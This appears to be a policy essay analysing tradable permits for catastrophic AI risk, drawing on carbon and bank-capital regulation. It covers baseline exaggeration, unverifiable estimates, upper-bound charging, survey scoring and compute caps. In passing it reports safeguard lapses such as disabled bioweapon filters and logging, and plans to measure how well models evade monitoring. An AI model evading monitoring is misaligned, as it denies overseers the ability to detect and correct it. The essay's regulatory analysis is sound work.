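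Suppose ten developers each have one model with a true risk of 1,000 in a million, and the regulator gives each developer free permits for 90% of its initial estimate. An honest developer receives 900 permits, needs 1,000, and has to buy 100 or make its model safer. A developer that overstates its risk by 30% at the start and understates it by 30% later receives 1,170 permits, needs 700 and can sell 470. If all ten do this, they have 11,700 permits and need 7,000, so the price is zero and nobody has to reduce any risk. The cap would have no effect even if all ten overstated and later understated their risk by just over 5%, which is far less than the uncertainty in any estimate of catastrophic risk.

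Companies' incentives in the carbon market reverse in the same way. Once they have their allowances, they gain by reporting lower emissions, but a verifier can compare their reports with fuel invoices. An AI regulator could require the same assessor and method for both estimates. That would prevent the crudest manipulation, but a developer could still attribute a lower estimate to new safeguards. When the estimates in the first example drop from 0.2% to 0.05%, developers may have exaggerated the risk at the start or made their models safer, or the evaluators may have been too lenient. Researchers who tried to separate over-allocation from abatement in the EU at least had reliable emissions data.

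Bank regulation is good evidence of how companies behave when their own risk estimates determine their costs. Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' capital, which absorbs losses. Since 2007, the international Basel II rules have let banks calculate how much capital they need using their own models of how likely borrowers are to default, once a supervisor has approved them.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German banks, which moved their loans to this system in stages. The researchers could therefore compare two banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year, when only one bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate. Banks reported lower default probabilities when the estimates affected their capital requirements, and actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' models predicted.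 The effect was larger for loans where a small change in the estimate greatly reduced the capital required. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they had reported as safer, which suggests they knew the real risk.

Companies can choose low risk estimates without lying. Colliard (2013), in *Rational blinders*, cites a comparison of academic credit risk models in which the most optimistic model required 18% less capital than the most pessimistic for the same sample of bonds. A bank could choose the optimistic model and defend it. AI leaves more room for such choices, since estimates of how much it adds to the damage from one kind of cyberattack can differ tenfold depending on who makes them.

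AI developers also supply many of the estimates. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to send the state a risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Outside assessors are not always independent either. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the "external" assessor, decided what to examine and could sometimes block publication of bad results.

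Developers don't always choose the most favorable rating. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low" in August 2026 even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that senior staff had argued both ways. But Anthropic's costs did not depend on the rating. The German banks also gave higher estimates when the estimates did not affect how much capital they had to hold.

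### What a zero price does

A surplus doesn't always bring the price to zero. Permits that developers can bank could keep some value, as EU allowances did after 2008. Permits could also have a price early in the year, before evaluators finish their work.

When permits have a price of zero, the scheme gives developers no extra reason to work on safety, although they may still do so because they fear lawsuits, lost customers or a catastrophe. The scheme could do harm if a government dropped other safety rules because it believed the cap had replaced them.

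One advantage of a zero price is that developers gain nothing by understating risk, because the permits they would save are worthless. Once the regulator tightens the cap, a lower estimate saves them money. Colliard's theoretical analysis of banking describes a similar effect. Stricter capital requirements reduce lending and raise interest rates, which makes it more profitable for banks to get around the rules with an optimistic risk model, and this can increase their average risk. Tightening a generous cap on AI risk could likewise make risk estimates less accurate.

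### Checking estimates afterwards

A permit market would produce a record similar to the EU's verified emissions, because the regulator could add up the permits that developers need. In the ten-model example, the total is 0.5%, so the regulator could see that the cap is above the evaluated risk. But it would have nothing like fuel invoices to check the 0.5% against.

A year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a regulator thinks the ten models' total risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5% a year. The chance of a quiet year is 99.5% if the lower figure is right and 95% if the higher one is, so after one quiet year the regulator should still give the higher figure a 48.8% chance. After ten, it would be 38.6%. The evidence would favor the lower figure by 20 to 1 only after about 65 quiet years, and that assumes the risk stays the same even though developers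 keep replacing their models.

Colliard makes a similar point about banks. Capital requirements for loans are meant to cover a bank's losses in 99.9% of years. If a bank reports a risk ten times too low, a regulator who only looks for losses larger than the required capital would take a hundred years on average to notice. Errors in trading models show up much sooner, because banks estimate a daily loss that they should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Studies that Colliard cites find that banks even overstated this risk, perhaps because the penalties for understating it were high.

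But frequent checks don't always work. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) finds that underreporting by American banks rose by 50% and the risk they reported fell by 35% after a rule change meant to measure their trading risk better.

A catastrophe would be strong evidence that the estimates had been too low, but it would come too late. Colliard notes that a bank with a very optimistic model can take on so much debt that it is already bankrupt by the time the regulator should punish it. Similarly, an AI developer could hardly pay for a catastrophe.

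Smaller incidents can provide evidence earlier. Anthropic discovered that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors and that the same setting had switched off the logging of suspicious requests. It had a Claude model search the transcripts, and staff read the 62 flagged conversations that did not come from its own teams or deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, according to The Next Web. Anthropic nevertheless raised its February rating from "very low" to "low" and concluded that other, similar problems were more likely than it had thought.

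An assessor can find out afterwards whether safeguards worked, who had access and whether anyone tried to misuse a model, so the premise that nobody can check an estimate is too strong. But these findings correct only parts of an estimate, and someone still has to judge how often a gap in safeguards would end in mass deaths.

The evidence can also arrive late. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar describes incidents that occurred during the company's tests of its models. According to Anthropic, the earliest happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. The company began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and Casar's office doubts that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

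Continuous monitoring would find some problems sooner, but it doesn't measure the probability of catastrophe. The method in *CENTRY* infers an AI system's risk from its behavior without directly observing the probability of harm, so someone has to calibrate its ratings.

A regulator could also compare the evaluated total with expert surveys. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts who put the risk from dangerous AI capabilities at the equivalent of almost 5% a year, about ten times the evaluated total in the example. Such a gap would be reason to re-examine the evaluations, but it would not prove them wrong, because the experts also counted financial disasters and models that didn't exist yet.

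### A cap set from tolerable risk

The main objection to the argument is that a cap doesn't need a baseline. A government could decide how much risk the public should accept and set the cap at that level, however risky current models are.

Other industries have limits of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, and one below one in a million broadly acceptable.

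*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how to apply such limits to AI. A regulator chooses a tolerable level of risk and then models the ways an AI system could cause harm. It uses these models to work out how capable a system can be, without added safeguards, before the risk exceeds that level.

AI developers have not yet provided such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that none of them expresses its risk tolerance as a product of probability and severity. xAI's threshold for misuse, for example, is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, with no probability attached. The tolerable level of risk is a political choice that a government could make itself, so this gap does not seriously weaken the objection.

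A cap based on tolerable risk avoids the EU's original mistake. If a government accepts a total of 0.1% a year, it issues 1,000 permits, and developers can't get more by exaggerating their current risk. The developers in the ten-model example need 5,000, so permits have a price and developers have to reduce their evaluated risk by 80%. If the evaluations are right, the true total falls to 0.1%.

If the evaluations are ten times too low, the true total risk falls from about 5% to about 1%, which is still ten times what the public agreed to accept. Scarce permits also give developers more reason to understate their risk.

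The regulator could add a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires one, to allow for evaluations that miss some of a model's abilities and safeguards that fail. To cover a tenfold error, the regulator would have to lower the cap from 0.1% to 0.01%.

Another option is to base permits on something easier to count. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a cap on the computing used for high-stakes training runs, with a multiplier that depends on independent evaluations of risk. If the multiplier ranged from 0.5 to 2, for illustration, a lenient evaluation could reduce a developer's permit requirement by at most 75%, whereas under a cap based on estimated risk, a tenfold underestimate of the probability of catastrophe would reduce it by 90%. But Christoph concedes that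 "compute is not harm", and developers could stay under a computing cap while their models became more dangerous.

### When a strict cap is out of reach

A cap based on tolerable risk may be impossible to meet. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of the 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Even with pragmatic safety efforts, they put every risk above 5% over the same period, or about 1% a year. If a regulator accepted these figures, such efforts could not bring even the lowest-rated risk down to 0.1% a year, and developers would have to withdraw models.

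Some prominent figures in AI also give high estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says 10 to 20% but calls any such number a "wild guess".

People who trust these estimates may think it right to ban the riskiest models, but a ban doesn't need a permit market. A government that wants to avoid a ban would have to raise the cap to a level developers can meet. To find that level, it would have to estimate the current risk and how much safety work could reduce it. The cap would then depend on a baseline again, with the same incentive to exaggerate it. Similarly, Kyoto targets did little to limit the national totals in the EU.

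It is hard to choose a cap that constrains developers but that they can still meet, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a regulator's median estimate of total risk is 1 unit, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. There is then about a two-thirds chance that the total lies between 0.1 and 10 units. Suppose also that developers can remove at most half of the risk without withdrawing models.

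With a cap of 0.9, there is a 48% chance that the total starts below the cap, which makes the price zero. There is a 40% chance that the total is above 1.8, in which case halving it would not bring it down to the cap. That leaves a 12% chance that developers have to reduce risk and can reduce it enough, compared with 20% in the carbon version of this calculation.

| Cap | Price is zero | Developers have to cut and can meet the cap | Cap is out of reach |
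|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 8% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 48% | 12% | 40% |
| 10 | 84% | 6% | 10% |

A government that tolerates little risk would choose a cap like the one in the top row, which is usually out of reach. Even the best possible cap would have a 50% chance of landing in the middle column only if developers could remove more than 95% of the risk, or if the regulator reduced the standard deviation from a factor of ten to a factor of about 1.7.

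The calculation also assumes that evaluations eventually find the true total. If they don't, permits can trade at an ordinary price while the true risk is far above the cap.

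## Which of the EU's corrections would work for AI risk permits

A market in risk permits can fail because the cap is too generous or because the estimates understate the risk. The EU has had reliable emissions data since 2006, so its corrections deal almost entirely with generous caps. In the ten-model example, the regulator issues 18,000 permits, which cover 1.8 percentage points of risk, and evaluators then find that developers need only 5,000. The EU's methods could remove that surplus, but they would help much less if the true risk were 5% rather than the 0.5% the evaluators estimated.

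### Measuring first, and starting with a trial

The EU based its second cap on verified emissions. An AI regulator could likewise evaluate every model for a year before it issued any permits. It would then start from a total of 0.5% instead of 2% and could set a binding cap of 0.45% straight away. But a year of measuring would not correct evaluations that understate the risk.

AI developers might evaluate their risk more honestly in a year when nobody needs permits. The German banks that Behn and colleagues studied gave higher default estimates when those estimates did not affect their capital requirements. But developers would know that the results would determine the cap, so they would have a reason to exaggerate the risk, as European companies did in 2004. Auctioning the permits would weaken that motive, because no developer would get more free permits by reporting a higher risk.

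The main drawback is that the results would soon be out of date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from 38 tests into a single scale of AI ability. The best models gain about 0.55 units a year on it, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Data from a baseline year would describe models that developers were already replacing, whereas a power station that burned coal in 2005 usually still burned coal in 2008.

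A short trial with permits that expire, like the EU's first phase, would keep a generous cap from doing lasting damage. The 13,000 unused permits would become worthless when the trial ended, and the regulator could start again with a lower cap. A trial would also show whether two teams of evaluators, working separately, produce similar risk estimates for the same model. If the estimates differ by a factor of ten, they are unreliable. Similar estimates would be weaker evidence of reliability, since both teams could overlook the same danger.

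Mistakes during a trial would be more serious for AI than they were for carbon. Later caps can offset the extra CO2 from three years of loose caps, but they cannot undo a catastrophe. If the true risk from the ten models is 5% a year, a three-year trial carries a 14% chance of catastrophe, so the regulator would need other safety rules in force during that time.

### Banking and a minimum price

If developers could bank permits and expected a tighter cap later, permits would keep some value even in a year with a surplus. That would give developers a reason to make their models safer now.

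But banked permits could also delay the correction of a measurement error. Suppose developers receive 1.8 points a year, use 0.5 and bank the other 1.3, so that after ten years they have 13 points in the bank. Evaluators then discover that their estimates were ten times too low, so developers need 5 points a year, 3.2 more than they receive. The bank covers that shortage for four years. Without banking, developers would have had to reduce risk at once.

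Carbon allowances don't have this problem because a tonne of CO2 is the same amount in any year. The AI regulator could convert old permits at ten to one whenever evaluators changed their method. That would be unfair to developers who had saved permits by making their models safer, because they would lose as much as developers whose models had only looked safe. Developers who expected a conversion would also have little reason to save permits.

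A minimum auction price, like the one that kept RGGI allowances from becoming worthless, works even under a slack cap, where it is effectively a fee on estimated risk. If the regulator auctioned all the permits and accepted no less than $100,000 for each, the ten developers would pay $500 million for the 5,000 they need, and a developer that reduced its model's estimated risk by a fifth would save $10 million.

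The fee is only as accurate as the risk estimates. If the estimates are ten times too low, developers pay $10,000 instead of $100,000 for each actual one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A minimum price also restores the incentive to understate risk, which developers don't have when permits cost nothing.

### A reserve for unused permits

The regulator could also copy a simplified version of the EU's Market Stability Reserve. Each year it would issue 1.8 points, minus 24% of whatever developers had banked by the end of the previous year, and cancel the permits it withheld. Developers would use 0.5 points a year, so

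new bank = old bank + 1.8 − 24% of old bank − 0.5.

| End of year | Points banked with the reserve | Points banked without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.29 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 4.04 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 5.07 | 13.0 |
| Long run | 5.42 | no limit |

The bank levels off near 5.4 points because 24% of 5.4 is 1.3, the same as the yearly surplus. From then on the regulator issues only the 0.5 points that developers use each year, but the bank still holds almost eleven years' worth of permits. Permits never become scarce, so traders who understood the rules would pay nothing for them.

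That changes only if the cap itself falls. If it fell by 0.1 points a year, the bank would peak at about 3.3 points in the sixth year and run out after 17 years. Without the reserve, developers would still have 8.5 points banked then. A reserve therefore makes a falling cap effective sooner, but it cannot replace one.

The reserve also depends on auctions. *Mean-field model for pollution abatement via cap and trade mechanism* (2026) analyses how a regulator can influence the price by choosing how many new permits to issue, assuming the regulator cannot take back permits that companies already own. The EU's reserve likewise works by reducing future auctions. In the example, the regulator ends up withholding 1.3 of every 1.8 points, so it would have to auction at least 72% of its permits. If it gave most of them away to win developers' support, the reserve would have too few permits to withhold.

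Because the reserve counts permits, it responds only to estimated risk. If the evaluations are ten times too low, every number in the table stays the same while the true risk is 5% a year. The reserve does reduce the problem with banking. If evaluators corrected their estimates after ten years, the 5.07 banked points would delay the shortage by one year instead of four.

### Charging for an upper bound

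A regulator that distrusts the risk estimates could require developers to hold permits for a model's highest plausible risk instead of the central estimate. In the earlier calculation based on Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, that would raise a developer's requirement from about 307 permits to about 4,600.

Suppose a model's central estimate is 500 in a million, and errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The level that the true risk has only a 5% chance of exceeding is

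upper bound = central estimate × (typical error factor)^1.645.

| Typical error | Permits needed at the upper bound |
|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | about 1,560 |
| Factor of 3 | about 3,050 |
| Factor of 10 | about 22,100 |

This gives developers a reason to pay for better evidence. Tests that cut the typical error from a factor of ten to a factor of three would save a developer about 19,000 permits, even if the central estimate stayed at 500. If the regulator charged for the central estimate instead, better tests would be as likely to raise the developer's costs as to lower them.

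In this example, even a regulator with no wish to be cautious should charge for more than the central estimate, because the overall chance of a catastrophe is the average of all the possible values, weighted by how likely each is. With a typical error of a factor of ten, a few very high values pull that average up to about 14 times the central estimate.

An upper bound is still an estimate, though, and it can be too low. If the true risk is 5,000 in a million, the 22,100 permits in the bottom row cover it. But a developer that persuaded the regulator that the typical error is a factor of three would hold only 3,050, which is too few. Developers would therefore prefer assessors who sound certain to honest ones who admit they know little, because a smaller stated error means buying fewer permits. A range based on known scenarios also leaves out catastrophes that nobody has listed.

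The burden on developers could be very heavy. If the typical error were a factor of ten, the ten models would need about 221,000 permits, but the cap would allow only 18,000. Developers would have to reduce the upper bounds by 92% or withdraw models. New kinds of models would need the most permits because evaluators know the least about them. Small developers would find it hardest to pay for tests.

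Upper bounds protect the public only if the regulator bases the cap on how much risk is tolerable and keeps it there. To make the scheme affordable, the regulator might multiply the cap by 44 as well, which would cancel out the caution and leave only the reward for better evidence.

### Independent evaluators

Evaluators whom the developer neither chooses nor pays have less reason to report a low figure. They also need enough access to judge the risk. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access so they could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That is a reasonable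 concern for a safety regulator too, since publishing the evidence might increase risk.

An AI permit regulator could get a legal right to see everything, but outside researchers still could not check its figures. In the EU's carbon market, anyone can look up a plant's verified emissions and compare them with its allowances.

Full access would not settle every disagreement either. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. From this evidence, METR estimated that AI itself accounted for 80% of the speedup in Anthropic's research over the past year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company would also have expanded the computing power it uses for research, and that counting this reduces AI's share to below 50%.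 Both estimates concern something that has already happened, which should be easier to judge than the probability of a future catastrophe.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to go further by having evaluators from several organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would check safety practices, report incidents and track measurements such as how much AI research AI systems do. Several organizations are harder to influence than one, especially if a regulator assigns and pays them.

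This kind of scrutiny is expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that even large companies that can afford the most thorough audits may find them too burdensome. Qualified people are also scarce, as Murray and colleagues found with cybersecurity experts. A permit scheme would need specialists in several fields for every new model.

### Rewards for honest answers

Trout proposes a way to use what developers know without making them hand over secret documents. The government would survey independent experts and developers regularly, perhaps every year. It would ask, for example, how likely an AI system trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a given disaster within a given time. A developer could train a new frontier model only if it took part in the latest survey. Trout would use the answers to set insurance fees, but a permit regulator could use them to decide how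 many permits a model needs.

Respondents would also predict how others will answer. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, then scores each answer against these predictions:

score for an answer = logarithm of (share who gave it ÷ share predicted to give it).

In an invented example, respondents predict that 15% will put a risk above 0.1%, and 30% actually do. The score for that answer is the logarithm of 2, or 0.69. The score for the majority's answer is the logarithm of 0.70 ÷ 0.85, or −0.19. An expert with an unpopular view can therefore earn more than one who follows the majority. (The full method also rewards accurate predictions.)

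Respondents can expect to score best by answering honestly, because people treat their own view as a clue to what others think. Those who consider AI dangerous tend to expect that view to be more common than other respondents do, so their sincere answer is the one most likely to prove more common than predicted. The scoring doesn't require anyone to check whether the estimate was right, which makes it attractive for events that have not happened.

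But the method rewards sincere answers, whether or not they are correct. If nearly all the experts overlook the same danger, they will sincerely report a low risk. Honesty is also a respondent's best strategy only if they expect most others to be honest. Trout would therefore ensure that the large majority of respondents are independent experts with no stake in the result, which again requires many experts.

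Developers have a reason to report low risks, and Trout suggests two ways to counter this. The first is for the government to raise the rewards until they exceed what a developer gains by lying. Suppose the regulator averages the answers of 100 respondents, and one of them is a developer that needs 1,000 permits at $100,000 each. If the developer understates its risk by 30%, the average falls by 0.3%, which saves it three permits, or $300,000. If all 100 respondents received rewards of that size, the survey would cost $30 million.

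Alternatively, the government could ignore a developer's answers when it calculates that developer's own fee. This costs nothing, though developers could still agree to give low answers about each other. Trout expects such an agreement to break down because each developer would benefit if its competitors' fees rose. This check would be weaker in a permit market, because higher estimates for competitors would make them buy more permits, which would raise the price for everyone who still needed to buy.

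Trout would also fine developers for collusion, reward whistleblowers and forbid participants to survey experts shortly before the government does. The scoring depends on people predicting others' answers from their own knowledge, and a recent survey would tell them what to predict. But outside researchers regularly publish surveys that would have the same effect, and a regulator would hardly want to discourage that research.

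Unlike an audit, a survey lets developers share what their private information implies about risk without revealing the information itself, but nobody can check the reasoning behind the numbers they give. Trout considers the theory sound, and the available studies support it, but he says the scoring method needs more testing.

Some of the fees would pay for safety research. Each developer would prefer that others fund tests that all of them can use, so Trout proposes a matching formula that favors projects with many backers. Under the usual version, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If a single developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing.

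### A cap on computing power

A regulator could avoid estimating risk by capping something it can count. Computing power is the obvious candidate because data centers already measure it and charge customers for it. Christoph proposes tradable permits for the computing used in high-stakes training runs, with random audits and rising penalties to make cheating more expensive than complying.

Christoph cites the EU's early over-allocation and price crash as a problem that regulators later fixed by tightening the cap. That reasoning works well for a cap on computing power. The first cap might be too loose, but after a year the regulator would know how much computing developers had used and could use that figure to set the next cap, as the Commission did with emissions in 2006.

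Accurate counting helps only if the quantity counted is closely related to the danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that regulators can estimate computing power before a model exists and check the figure with data centers. But the report considers computing power a poor predictor of risk, partly because it does not reflect how people will use the model, and advises against relying on it alone.

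The AI allowances that Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi propose in *AI Cap-and-Trade* are for a different purpose. They want to reduce energy use and help smaller companies compete, so they would limit only the computing that companies use to run models for customers. They reject a cap that would also cover development as harmful to research. Each company would receive free allowances:

allowances = computing used × benchmark energy per operation × adjustment for the company.

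A company that uses less energy per operation than the benchmark has allowances to sell. But allowances increase with computing use, so the total can keep growing as long as companies become more efficient. That may suit Bornstein and Bedi's aims, but it would not limit the danger from AI.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* also proves that companies would use less computing under the scheme, assuming that permits have a positive price. In one version of its model, a permit price equal to the cost of the computing itself reduces use by 29%. If the government issued too many permits, as the EU did in its first phase, the price would be zero and the reduction would disappear.

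### Estimates return through the multiplier

A narrow range for the risk multiplier in Christoph's scheme would limit the damage from a bad evaluation, but it would also limit how much the scheme can reward safety. If multipliers ran from 0.5 to 2, a model 100 times as dangerous as another trained with the same computing power would need at most four times as many permits.

Suppose the regulator instead makes the multiplier proportional to the estimated risk per unit of computing. Then

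permits = computing × (estimated risk ÷ computing) = estimated risk.

If the multiplier is the estimated risk per unit of computing power, computing power cancels out and the regulator is again charging for an estimated probability of catastrophe. Any multiplier is a compromise between ignoring differences in risk and relying on estimates of them.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a similar measure, but would use it to decide how strict a developer's safety requirements should be. The measure multiplies a model's computing power by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how widely it is connected to other systems. The paper acknowledges that these scores are estimates, but compares them to the risk weights in bank regulation, which it says have still been useful. The German evidence on banks' default estimates is a reason to be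 less confident that such scores would be useful.

The independence score also has a moving baseline, because it compares each model with the most independent system so far. If a new system were twice as independent, an older model's score could drop from 1 to 0.5, and its measured risk would halve even though it was no safer.

### More capability from the same computing power

A tonne of CO2 does about as much harm next year as this year, but the same amount of computing power produces a more capable AI model each year because researchers find better training methods.

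Ho and colleagues estimate how quickly this happens. They compare models that Meta trained in the same way but with different amounts of computing, to measure how much ability extra computing adds. They then attribute the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. Their central estimate is that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold each year. After two years, a fixed cap would allow models as capable as those that would originally have needed 36 times as much computing.

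| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 6 times | 6 | 36 | 216 |
| 9 times | 9 | 81 | 729 |

The estimates in the table come from different methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of a 3-fold gain per year. Ho and colleagues get a 9-fold gain when they follow the models with the most efficient methods rather than the most capable ones. Their central estimate has a range from no gain to a 50-fold gain per year, mainly because they had only three families of models to work out the effect of computing from.

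A fixed cap would still slow progress, but not stop it. On Ho and colleagues' scale, better methods alone add about 0.3 units of ability a year, a little more than half of the total gain of 0.55. To hold ability constant, the regulator would have to cut the cap by 83% every year. The EU's cap fell by less than 2% in the first year of its third phase, and governments struggled to agree even on that.

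The regulator could instead issue permits for effective computing power, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training method, as Trout does for insurance fees. A government agency would estimate the efficiency factor. Its plausible range for a single year is 1 to 50, so relying on an estimate would bring back much of the uncertainty that a computing cap was meant to avoid.

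The figure of 36 times may be too high for a world with a cap. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. If a cap kept training runs from growing, developers would miss some of those gains.

Researchers also need computing power to find better methods. Christoph's cap would limit this computing power only if it covered experiments as well as high-stakes training runs. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to research labor to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research computing to the power of 0.45. If the cap halved the computing available for experiments, progress would slow by 27%. The yearly gain would fall from sixfold to about 3.7-fold, and the two-year gain from 36-fold to about 14-fold. But if AI systems doubled the amount of research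 labor, they would more than make up for the lost computing.

Scarcity can also speed up the search for better methods. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American limits on chip exports pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to match leading models at a fraction of the cost. They consider that a success, and it is for their purposes, but similar efficiency gains would weaken a cap meant to keep dangerous models from being built.

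### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Recent figures from Anthropic show that the computing power used to train a model has become a much weaker guide to its ability. The company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records, with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in training methods. A cap that covered only training runs above 10^26 operations would have missed those models.

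Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In response, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on the second stage, in which developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of ability. The three models would have counted as equal under a limit on loss, and Kaplan warns that such a limit could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

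Anthropic would rather test a finished model's abilities, measure how well it can evade monitoring and how much it contributes to AI research, and involve independent evaluators. The results would be more closely related to danger than computing power is, but a regulator would still have to convert them into a number of permits.

The disclosure also matters for plans that depend on finding large training runs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes one of them, "Plan A" by Larsen and colleagues, in which countries cap the total production of computing hardware and robots and auction tradable permits. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, backslashN called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power, because trailing developers outside the monitored data centers may soon have enough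 of it to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities require, and that Anthropic's statement does not rule out its strongest models having used more than 10^26 operations.

If a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today and efficiency improves sixfold a year, then two years from now an equally dangerous one will take about 3 × 10^24. The regulator would then have to monitor training runs one thirty-sixth the size, which many more companies could afford and which would be easier to hide.
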